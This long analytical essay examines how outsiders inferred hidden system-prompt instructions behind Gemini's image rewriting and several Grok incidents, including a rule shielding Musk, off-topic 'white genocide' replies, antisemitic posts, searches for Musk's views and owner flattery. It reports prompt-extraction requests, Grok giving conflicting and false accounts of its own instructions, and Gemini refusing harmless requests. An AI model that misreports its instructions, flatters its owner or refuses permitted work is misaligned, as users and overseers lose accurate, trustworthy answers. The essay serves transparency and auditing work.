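The best evidence that Gemini added words came from extracting the rewritten requests. McKay reports in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had used LinkedIn two weeks earlier to share a way to see them. Gostev observed that Gemini explicitly added mentions of different ethnicities. He posted this before the outcry, so the controversy can't have influenced him or the model. Ars Technica also mentions someone on X who claimed to have got Gemini to describe the system. This is weaker evidence because a model can produce a made-up description of itself.

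In Google's explanation of 23 February, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) admitted two faults. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Newton had attributed the apparent refusals to draw white men to the rewriting of prompts. If Raghavan was right, those refusals came from the second fault, and critics had mistakenly attributed both faults to one hidden rule.

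Raghavan confirms the topic and direction of the steering in his post but doesn't mention rewritten requests. The word "tuning" doesn't show which layer Google changed, because people use it both for further training and for adjusting a prompt, as OpenAI did in its system card. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. A few days after Raghavan's post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the steering a well-intended feature that the company had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). His description would fit any of the mechanisms.

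The table scores the three cases on four of the levels from the travel-assistant example. A guess gets no credit for anything the company had already announced or the user could read.

| Case | Topic | Direction | Content | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | No credit, OpenAI had announced it | No credit, OpenAI had announced it | Hit for the added race and gender terms; miss for the weights | Hit, confirmed by OpenAI |
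| DALL·E 3, 2023 | No credit, users could read the rewrites | No credit, same reason | No credit, same reason | Known from OpenAI's system card, not inferred |
| Gemini, 2024 | Hit | Hit, but some users overstated it as a ban on white people | Supported by extracted requests, not confirmed by Google | Probably added text, not confirmed by Google |

### Why text answers rarely reveal the words

The blank sign worked because DALL·E 2 received the user's words and OpenAI's as one description, so OpenAI's words could appear on the sign. A chat assistant, by contrast, receives the system prompt with markers that separate it from the user's message, and it is trained to follow that text without displaying it. If a company tells its assistant to present both sides of political disputes, the answers may be balanced but won't contain the instruction.

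Hidden facts are easier to detect than hidden rules. GPT-5 copied the current date into an answer to Willison because the date was useful there. An instruction about tone or emphasis affects the whole reply, but no particular word has to come from it.

The closest equivalent in text would be a product that adds words to the end of the user's message. A user could send an unfinished sentence and see whether the assistant completed it with something odd. This test might reveal a reminder inserted during the conversation, but would be much less likely to reveal a standing rule in the system prompt.

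The other way to detect additions to image requests was to find a subject that they did not suit, such as potato kings or the founding fathers. An auditor can try this with text too, by asking questions to which a suspected rule would give a strange answer. But the auditor has to suspect the right rule first, and the strangeness has to be easy to see. Anyone who knows a little history can tell that a picture of an Asian founding father is wrong. A slant in three paragraphs about tax policy is harder to notice, because the reader needs some idea of what a neutral answer would look like, and people disagree about that.

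## Grok before its prompts were published, February to May 2025

In February 2025 someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave Grok a hidden instruction that affected its answers about who spreads misinformation. In May someone changed the prompt of the @grok account on X, Musk's social network, and the account began replying to posts about baseball and television with comments on South African politics. Users noticed each change within hours, and xAI confirmed both. Grok's replies also described its instructions in each episode, and readers can easily confuse those descriptions with evidence from its behaviour.

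### February: the rule about sources

xAI released Grok 3 on Monday 17 February. By Saturday, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), it had called Musk the biggest source of misinformation in various conversations. xAI had already patched the prompt once that week, after Grok told users that Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, compares the prompt on 20 and 21 February and finds a new line aimed at that exact question. Slightly different wordings got past it.

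The rule about which sources Grok should ignore appeared on the weekend of 22–23 February 2025. Elektroniktidningen's *Så förklarade Grok sin censur av anklagelsen mot Elon Musk*, an article in a Swedish electronics magazine, reprints a conversation stamped 3:41 a.m. Pacific time that Sunday. The user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, and then to list every instruction in its system prompt. Grok declined to name anyone and listed five instructions, including "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

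The conversation also includes the reasoning Grok displayed before answering. The first draft in that reasoning named Musk and listed the five instructions underneath. Grok noted that the name conflicted with one of the instructions only after listing them, and several paragraphs later it settled on giving no name. So the user's request for the instructions may have caused the refusal. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes another archived conversation, in which Grok recited the same rule and still called Musk "a notable contender". It is hard to infer a rule from Grok's answers when the rule changes only some of them.

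There is no record of anyone suggesting that Grok had a rule about sources before Grok recited one. Elektroniktidningen writes that users first noticed that Grok had stopped giving its usual answer, and then asked it why. They could recognise the change because Grok's habit of naming Musk had been in the news since November. Grok's behaviour showed only that something had changed on a known topic, and retraining or different search results could also have changed the answer.

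Some users saw the rule without asking for it. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that they asked who the biggest misinformation spreader was with the "Think" setting on, and the rule appeared in the reasoning that this setting displays. TechCrunch reproduced the result once. This too was recitation, but it appeared in the model's reasoning, which xAI could hide. eWeek reports that Musk had said xAI would hide some of this reasoning to stop other developers from training models on it.

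The rule probably reached the model along with its search results. Wyatt Walls, an X user who posted the line on 23 February, described it as part of "the Grok prompt that returns search results", according to Latin Times (2025). The other recited lines fit this description. One forbids citations, and another forbids claims that "the references above" do not support. An auditor who tested Grok with search switched off might therefore have missed the rule.

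When TechCrunch published its report on Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again. If that was morning in California, xAI had removed the rule within about eight hours of the conversation in the Swedish magazine. By 2:15 p.m. Pacific time, Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, had confirmed the instruction on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

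The confirmation shows that the rule existed, but Babuschkin is the only source for who added it and why. VentureBeat reports that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change the prompt without review.

Babuschkin added that he was glad xAI was "keeping the prompts open". At that time, "open" meant only that the company did little to prevent people from extracting the prompts; it did not publish them. The prompt contained a line telling Grok not to show it. Babuschkin said this line was there to stop Grok from volunteering the text. Mowshowitz objected that a line allowing disclosure only on request would have had the same effect. Still, he gave xAI credit for barely protecting the prompt, and thought someone was certain to discover the change.

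### What Grok said after the rule was gone

About a week later, Jones asked Grok whether it had ever received such an instruction. Grok first denied it, then called the episode "a blip". The rule was no longer in its prompt by then, and Grok may have been repeating news reports. When asked the original question, it answered "Elon Musk" without qualification.

On 13 April The Decoder asked the question again, and both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now said that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), published on 16 May, revisited these tests. It added that, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed, and inferred that the company might be using another control, such as further training. When someone called for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good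 point".

This is the kind of behavioural inference an audit needs, because it is based on answers rather than recited text. But no record has come out to check it against, so it counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm. Training is a plausible source of the change, since Business Insider had reported in February, from internal documents and interviews with employees, that xAI was training Grok to favour right-wing views. But two models changed in the same way, so the cause could also be something they shared, such as a search tool.

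### 14 May: South Africa in unrelated replies

The @grok account replies in public when a user tags it in a post. On Tuesday 13 May, Musk, who was born in South Africa, shared a video on X about murdered white farmers there (Tufekci, 2025, *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind*). xAI later said that someone changed the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" the next morning. California was on daylight time, so the change may have come at about 4:15 a.m. local time.

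For several hours that Wednesday, many of the Grok account's replies brought up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a question about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, which Grok answered before discussing attacks on white farmers. Other users who got such replies had asked about a wrestling match, a picture of a dog or the number of times the streaming service HBO had changed its name. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, with documenting the behaviour first, and says that CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed it.

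Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the odd replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. The deletions make it hard to tell what share of Grok's replies the change affected, or how soon after 3:15 the first odd one appeared.

Observers proposed explanations for the replies before xAI gave one. Marcus, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, connected them with Musk's own posts on the subject. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely cause because, as Platformer relays it, someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly and with no regard for side effects would edit the prompt.

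An assistant's obsession with one subject does not by itself show whether the cause is its prompt or a change to the model. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its assistant that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic did this without a prompt, by finding and amplifying the part of the model's internal activity that represented the bridge. Someone who saw only the answers could not have told which method had been used. With Grok, the speed and clumsiness of the change made the prompt the better guess, and the February episode had shown that xAI's staff could change the prompt quickly.

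### What Grok said it had been told

Grok gave conflicting accounts of its instructions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok said no when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote "white genocide". *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports other replies in which Grok said its creators had told it to accept the story. Grok later denied receiving any such order and blamed an over-weighted part of its training data.

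The most detailed version came from Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton sociologist who also writes for The New York Times. Defector reports that she posted a screenshot in which Grok gave what it called "the verbatim instruction" from its system prompt. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* quotes part of that instruction, under which Grok was to accept the narrative "as real" and reflect it in its responses "even if the query is unrelated".

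The part of this text about unrelated queries matches what happened. The order to accept the narrative as real fits less well, because many of the replies hedged. One called the claim "highly debated" and described what "some argue". A model may only partly follow an order that conflicts with its training, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the text was false. Grok's other replies about an order from its creators agree with the screenshot in substance, but this is weaker evidence because Grok searches X, where its earlier replies were already circulating.

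xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday 15 May, which was already 16 May in Europe. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had got around the company's code review and violated its policies. xAI did not say who had made it.

The company's statement confirms that the prompt was changed and, in context, what topic the change concerned, but the company did not say what response the change called for or whether it mentioned unrelated posts. It doesn't seem to have released the altered text, so the wording in Tufekci's screenshot remains unverified output from Grok. Grok's accounts conflicted, and one of them was bound to come closest to the statement, so the screenshot's closeness to it is not evidence that the wording is accurate.

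Outside researchers got similar responses by putting their own text in front of prompts, according to ScheerPost's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* (2025). The text included instructions to treat the claims of genocide as true and to cite chants such as "Kill the Boer", a song from the struggle against apartheid. This shows that a short instruction is enough to produce such replies, which makes xAI's explanation more credible, but it doesn't recover the original instruction. The researchers' text, as quoted, contains no order to raise the subject unasked, while the text in the screenshot does. If both can produce off-topic replies, the replies can't be used to tell which is closer to what xAI's bot received.

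The table scores both episodes on the five levels from the travel-assistant example.

| Level | February, rule about sources | May, South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed | Hit | Hit |
| Topic | Hit | Hit |
| Direction | No credit, no known guess came before the recited text | Not settled, xAI did not describe the response |
| Content | No credit, users read it and xAI confirmed it | Not settled, xAI released no text |
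| Layer | No credit, users read it in the recited text | Hit, xAI confirmed it |

In May, the correct guess that Grok's behaviour came from its system prompt was the closest these episodes come to successfully inferring a hidden instruction from behaviour. Those who made the guess could also draw on the February case and Grok's own claims, which were both public.

### Why off-topic replies are so easy to detect

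An instruction that affects unrelated questions produces answers that almost never occur otherwise. Let *r* be the chance that a reply to an unrelated post brings up the topic with the instruction in force, and *b* the chance without it. If the replies are independent, each one that brings up the topic multiplies the odds in favour of an instruction, or some other deliberate change, by *r*/*b*. As an invented example, suppose the altered bot brought up South Africa in 1 of every 10 unrelated replies and a normal one would do so in 1 of every 100,000. A single such reply then multiplies the odds by 10,000.

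A rule like the one in February is harder to detect from Grok's answers. If Grok declined to name anyone in 20% of its answers before the rule and 50% after it, each refusal would multiply the odds that the rule exists by only 2.5. It would take about 10 refusals in a row to match the evidence from one off-topic reply about baseball. The auditor would also need to know the earlier refusal rate. Users roughly knew it in February, but only because the question was already famous.

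Screenshots on social media are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because people post the strangest replies they see. If a normal bot wrote a million unrelated replies a day, 10 of them would bring up South Africa by chance at the rate assumed above, and all 10 might go viral. CNBC reporters avoided most of this problem by asking Grok their own questions, and they saw the same behaviour.

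Users could notice the problem without deciding what a neutral answer would be, as with Gemini's images of the founding fathers. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen its effects, and they would have had to judge whether the answers were slanted. Platformer expects later interventions to be subtler and more relevant to the question, which would remove both advantages.

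### The Holocaust replies

On 15 May, a day after the off-topic replies, Grok cast doubt on the historical finding that the Nazis murdered about six million Jews. It attributed the figure to "mainstream" sources and wrote that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives".

Reports differ on what xAI said about the cause. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* states that the company blamed the earlier unauthorized change. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the change and the reply were connected. Two days later it suggested that the reply might have been a side effect of the change, because the altered prompt had reportedly instructed Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The claim about that instruction again comes from Grok's own account of its prompt.

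The off-topic replies had stopped on Wednesday, so if xAI had restored the old prompt by then, the altered text could not have caused a reply on Thursday. xAI may have removed only part of the change. But Grok's ordinary prompts also contained instructions of this kind. The five lines that Grok recited in February included one to "critically examine the establishment narrative", and the prompt that xAI published for the @grok account after the May episode describes Grok as "extremely skeptical". Either could have made the model more likely to doubt a well-established figure without any unauthorized change.

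The Decoder found that by 21 May, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. This shows that something had changed again, but it doesn't identify the change. Only rerunning the test with each candidate prompt could do that, and nobody outside xAI had a confirmed copy of the altered prompt.

### What xAI put on GitHub

In its statement xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every change to a file. It also promised tighter review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The prompts were online by 16 May. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, lists the prompts there on that date as those for the Grok chat assistant, its research feature DeepSearch, the Grok Explain feature on X and the Grok bot on X.

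The files are templates, so two users can receive different prompts from the same file. In the chat assistant's file, for example, the line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and the lines about remembering earlier conversations appear only if memory is on. An auditor who wants the exact text of a prompt therefore has to know the settings as well as the file.

The publication also made it possible to check an earlier extraction. Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), an entry in an online collection, gives a text that a user got from the chat assistant on 4 May, 12 days before the release. Like the official file, it opens by introducing "Grok 3 built by xAI" and listing the same first three abilities in the same order, ending with web search. The official template then has optional lines on memory, while the extracted copy goes straight on to image generation,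 as it would for a user without memory. The user could not have copied the text from the official repository, which did not exist yet, so the match is cleaner evidence for extraction than Zheng and colleagues' comparison with a Grok prompt that was already public. However, it concerns the chat assistant, not the bot that someone altered on 14 May.

Readers of the new files disagreed about how much steering they contained. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mainly technical instructions and no sign of influence on content. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* highlighted the instruction to be "extremely skeptical". That instruction is easy to overlook because it mentions no political topic, but it could affect answers on many political topics.

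With a dated public record, an auditor who notices a change in Grok's answers can check whether the prompt changed at about the same time and read which words xAI added or removed. An auditor can also write down a guess before checking it against the published prompt, which nobody could do in February without persuading Grok to recite its instructions. If the answers change but the published text doesn't, there is some reason to look at other parts of the system. When Grok's answers softened in April, outsiders had only xAI's statement that the prompt was the same.

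The record begins after the two episodes that led to it, so it can't be used to check either one. It is also only as complete as xAI makes it. Willison noted in July 2025 that the company updated the repository by hand, and that text xAI blamed for a later incident had never appeared there. Someone who slips an instruction past code review, as xAI says happened in May, is unlikely to publish it too. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, thought that publication could be good, or could be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. xAI's promise covered only the prompts, but DiResta also wanted companies to disclose when they adjust a model in other ways, for example after a news event or on an executive's orders.

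## Grok after its prompts were published, from July 2025

xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts for about seven weeks when the @grok account on X began to praise Adolf Hitler. This time outsiders could read the account's instructions, and many of them found a line there that seemed to explain the replies. Within four days xAI blamed other lines, which it had never published.

### Two new lines in early July

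Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added two instructions about politics to the published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, summarises both. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The full text, which Willison printed, limited this to claims that were "well substantiated". Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

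Reports disagree about when Grok's prompt changed. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, who dated the change to Monday 7 July rather than the weekend. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the bot may have received the new lines before or after the date on the file.

Users soon complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right. In one reply, it called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Hansen attributed the shift to the new prompt. He had already read the edit, so he was using it to explain the answers, not inferring the instruction from them. He was probably right about the direction, because The New York Times also measured a shift to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed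 Grok's answers*.

### The replies about Hitler

On Tuesday 8 July a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok responded with antisemitic remarks about the surname. It named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the problem and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off replies from Grok's account at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. Around then Grok attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration", an explanation xAI later contradicted.

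Most outside explanations started from the published prompt. The Verge had reported the new lines the day before, in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, so outsiders already knew of a possible cause. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses, and pointed to the one about political incorrectness. On 10 July, Willison's best guess was that both new lines were the cause.

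xAI had by then deleted the suspicious language. According to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*, this happened late on Tuesday. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out the deletion, suggested that the line might have caused the replies, though he mentioned other recent changes too. The deletion seemed to confirm the guess, but a company in the middle of a scandal would probably remove a suspicious line whether or not it knew the cause.

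xAI published its own explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and a Dutch-language page, *Groks instructies*, reprints the statement with its technical details. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company wrote, an update to code "upstream" of the bot began to append a set of old instructions. The update was active for 16 hours, which fits the time at which xAI switched the replies off. The old set had 11 instructions, and xAI held three of them responsible:

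- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contains.

xAI wrote that these lines made Grok put engaging the user above its core values and reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Musk had given a rougher version on 9 July, when he said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

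Willison checked the first of the three lines against the repository and found that it had never appeared in the published prompts. But the old instructions did call Grok "extremely skeptical", as did the prompt that xAI published in May. xAI described the instructions as "deprecated", so they may come from a version of the bot's prompt that predates the repository. Their exact wording is slightly uncertain because xAI gives the first line once as "You tell like it is" and once as "You tell it like it is".

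### Which lines were to blame

xAI says it found the three lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt and checking whether the behaviour stops. This is a form of rerun test, but the company published no results, and it did not say whether it had also tested the two new lines that everyone could read. It also had a motive to prefer this explanation, which makes the scandal an accident with old code and not a result of the improvements that Musk had just advertised.

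Two facts that outsiders could check support xAI's account. The Hitler replies date from 8 July, after the reported code change, while the lines in the published prompt had appeared at least a day earlier. Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, also still had the line about politically incorrect claims in its prompt. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that the line survived another round of edits the following week. xAI is unlikely to have kept the line if its own tests had shown that it produced praise of Hitler, though a new model might respond to it differently. The line may still have contributed to the 8 July replies, since the bot presumably received the old instructions along with the current ones.

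The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, because small changes in wording do not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, xAI's training made the behaviour possible and the added text triggered it, so an auditor who blamed either the training or the prompt would have been partly correct.

Readers of a published prompt can easily attribute a behaviour to the wrong line. A careful reader will find a published line that caused the behaviour, but may also, with some probability *k*, find a suspicious line when the cause lies elsewhere. Finding a suspicious line multiplies the odds that the published text caused the behaviour by 1/*k*. Grok's prompts contained several instructions about media bias, scepticism and political correctness, so for a scandal about right-wing extremism *k* might have been as high as one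 half. If *k* was one half, finding a suspicious line should only have doubled the odds.

The July change also bypassed the tighter checks on prompt edits that xAI had promised in May. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), on the US Senate's website, lawmakers asked what had become of those checks. Reviewing edits to a prompt file might not have caught old text that other software added to the prompt.

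### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

Grok 4 displayed its searches as it worked, and within a day of the launch users noticed that some were for Musk's opinions. Willison heard about this from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, bought a subscription and reproduced it on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes similar searches on abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration.

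The searches Grok displayed were much better evidence than its answers. A one-word answer of "Israel" would have been consistent with almost any explanation, but a search restricted to one man's posts shows directly that the model was looking for his views.

Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions do not show why it looked for them. SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025) suggested in its headline that Grok had been instructed to do so, while ForkLog wrote that xAI seemed to have specifically tuned the model to take Musk's views into account. Willison thought a line in the system prompt would be the simplest explanation, but he rejected it after getting Grok to print its prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither of which mentioned Musk. For controversial questions that needed a search, the prompt told Grok to find sources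 representing all parties. It also let Grok reveal its instructions to any user who asked, which made a deliberately hidden line less likely.

Willison suggested instead that Grok often looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that it was "Grok 4 built by xAI" and that Musk owned xAI.

Other runs were consistent with this idea. One user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements, but not Musk's, and answer "Palestine". At that user's suggestion, Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". Grok then ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. An instruction to consult Musk on controversial topics should apply to both wordings, because the topic is the same. If Grok was instead searching for an opinion to present as its own, it would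 do so mainly when the question contains "you". But Willison reports only one run of the second wording, and the first gave different results for different users, so the contrast could be partly chance.

Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer, told the Associated Press that earlier oddities had come from prompt changes, but that this one seemed "baked into the core of Grok". xAI did not answer the agency's request for comment that Friday, according to Fast Company Middle East.

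xAI explained the searches on 15 July in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. According to the company, when Grok was asked for its opinion, its reasoning was that it had none as an AI but was Grok 4, built by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison had proposed almost exactly this explanation four days earlier. The Decoder reported that xAI had also left a developer's note in the prompt on 13 July, which said that this behaviour was not the policy xAI wanted and that the company was working on a fix to the underlying model.

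Willison's explanation is the best outside inference in any of the Grok episodes. The prompt only helped him rule out the obvious cause. He inferred the rest from what the model searched for and how its answer changed with the question. Again, the only confirmation comes from xAI, which hasn't published its training records, so nobody outside the company can rule out that someone deliberately tuned the model towards Musk's views.

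To stop the searches, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. The behaviour came from the model, not from an earlier prompt, so an auditor who saw it stop after the edit could have wrongly concluded that an earlier prompt had caused it.

The same statement covered a second problem. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none, and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". Search results caused such answers this time, but anyone who saw one a week after the scandal could reasonably have suspected that the old instructions were back in the prompt.

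### The exposed personas

In August 2025 Grok's website exposed instructions that xAI had written for its characters, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The characters included Ani, a romantic anime girl, as well as a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's prompt describes "a crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on the message board 4chan and sincerely believes wild theories. 404 Media reports that xAI told one persona to convince users of ideas such as a secret global cabal controlling the world.

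The persona prompts were probably not in the repository. xAI's GitHub description of the repository mentions only the chat assistant and the bot on X. In November the Future of Life Institute listed the prompts there for Grok 4, Grok 3, the Explain feature and the bot, along with the text xAI puts before API requests, but no persona prompts. Neither source dates from August, so xAI could in theory have published the persona prompts and then withdrawn them. But if it had, a website that exposed them would have revealed nothing new.

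Nobody is known to have inferred the conspiracist's instructions from its conversation. Lawmakers had asked about a "conspiracy" version of Grok in their July letter, so the idea of such a character was known before its prompt was. Much of the prompt isn't undisclosed steering, because a user who picks a conspiracy theorist has asked for conspiracy theories. But someone who chose the character for fun might not expect it to try to convince them, or to have been instructed to keep them engaged by asking follow-up questions. Those questions would also be nearly impossible to recognise as the effect of a hidden rule, since assistants without such a rule ask them too.

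### November: praise for Musk

In November 2025, the @grok account began praising Musk absurdly. It called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The Daily Dot describes a reply in which Grok said it would sooner wipe out Slovakia than disable Musk's brain. At least some of these posts were soon deleted.

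404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* inferred that someone had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) compared Grok's praise of Musk with xAI's prompt repository, which had been updated three days earlier. The additions included a ban on "snarky one-liners" and another instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs. The reporter found nothing that clearly explained the praise. If anything, the new text would discourage it, although the instruction about Musk's beliefs does not forbid flattering him.

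The reporter also asked Grok's private chatbot to compare Musk with James, and its reply rated James's physique higher. If the two products ran the same model, the cause was more likely to be something particular to the bot on X, such as its prompt, its search results or the posts it was replying to. One comparison is weak evidence, though, and the products may have been running different models. xAI had just introduced Grok 4.1, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, also describes a new filter for users' requests. xAI updated the prompt on about the same day, so an auditor could not use the timing to separate the effects of the model, the filter and the prompt.

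Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok. Some of the questions did invite ridiculous answers, but users could test his explanation by asking the same question about someone else. VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API* reports that Grok was often far more critical when users replaced Musk's name with Bill Gates's or another. If the wording alone had caused the praise, Gates should have received similar praise. The article gives no counts, and people may have posted only the most striking pairs. Even if every pair had differed this way, that would show that Grok treated Musk differently, but not whether the reason was its training, posts it had found on X or a hidden line in its prompt.

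Nor did the lack of such a line in the repository settle the matter. Let *p* be the auditor's initial probability that a hidden instruction caused the behaviour, and *u* the chance that such an instruction would be missing from the published text. After the auditor has read the text and found nothing, the probability is

*p*′ = *pu* / (*pu* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the auditor starts with a probability of 60%. If xAI's publication were nearly complete, with *u* at 5%, finding nothing would lower the probability to 7%. With *u* at 50%, it would fall only to 43%. Both values of *u* are invented, but the unpublished July instructions gave auditors good reason to use a value above 5%.

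### Scoring the reports and the guesses

An accurate report of what Grok did can come with a wrong guess about its prompt, so the table scores the two separately.

| Episode | Report of the behaviour | Guess about the cause | Score for the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic replies, July | Correct | The published line on politically incorrect claims | Hit for prompt text as the layer; probable false alarm for the line; miss for the instructions on tone |
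| Searches for Musk's views, July | Correct, but not in every run | An instruction to consult Musk | False alarm, on the printed prompt and xAI's account |
| Searches for Musk's views, July | Same | The model's knowledge of who built and owns it | Hit, confirmed by xAI |
| Personas, August | No known report | None | Miss for the conspiracist's text, though nobody is known to have looked for it |
| Praise of Musk, November | Correct | Someone reprogrammed Grok | Not settled |

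People who asked Grok 4 about Israel sometimes received an answer based on Musk's opinions. They had the same reason to object whether this came from an instruction, as was wrongly suspected, or from a tendency of the model. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy and for any accusation that xAI intended the behavior.

### What the repository left out

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts used across its Grok products. xAI was more open than most of its competitors, but "full" was an overstatement, given the unpublished July instructions and the personas missing from the institute's own list.

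In July, Willison had urged xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. The dates of later updates suggest that xAI kept updating it by hand. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompts were last updated on 2 September, although the company had released a new model, Grok 4 Fast, in the meantime. The next known update is the one The Verge found in November.

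By the end of May 2026, xAI's repository of Grok prompts had not changed for about six months, according to *grok-prompts*, a SourcePulse page that tracks GitHub activity and rated the project's responsiveness as "Inactive". xAI had probably not stopped changing its prompts, since it had edited them several times in a single week in July 2025, and by 2026 an unofficial collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, was listing prompts for a newer model, Grok 4.2, with several personalities. Someone who noticed odd behaviour in Grok in the spring of 2026 could compare it with an official text from the previous autumn or go back to relying on leaks.

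## What the public Claude and ChatGPT prompts leave out

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024, nine months before xAI put Grok's on GitHub, and has continued to publish them since. Leaked copies contain long passages that are missing from the official versions. When ChatGPT suddenly began flattering users in April 2025, outsiders trying to explain the change had only leaked prompts to work from, and a real edit to the prompt misled them about the cause.

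### What Anthropic publishes

Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced on 26 August 2024 that the company was publishing its system prompts, according to ITPro. An early version of Anthropic's page covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, and marked changes in bold. Willison (2026) noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the oldest entries date from July 2024. He called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, which overlooks xAI's neglected repository.

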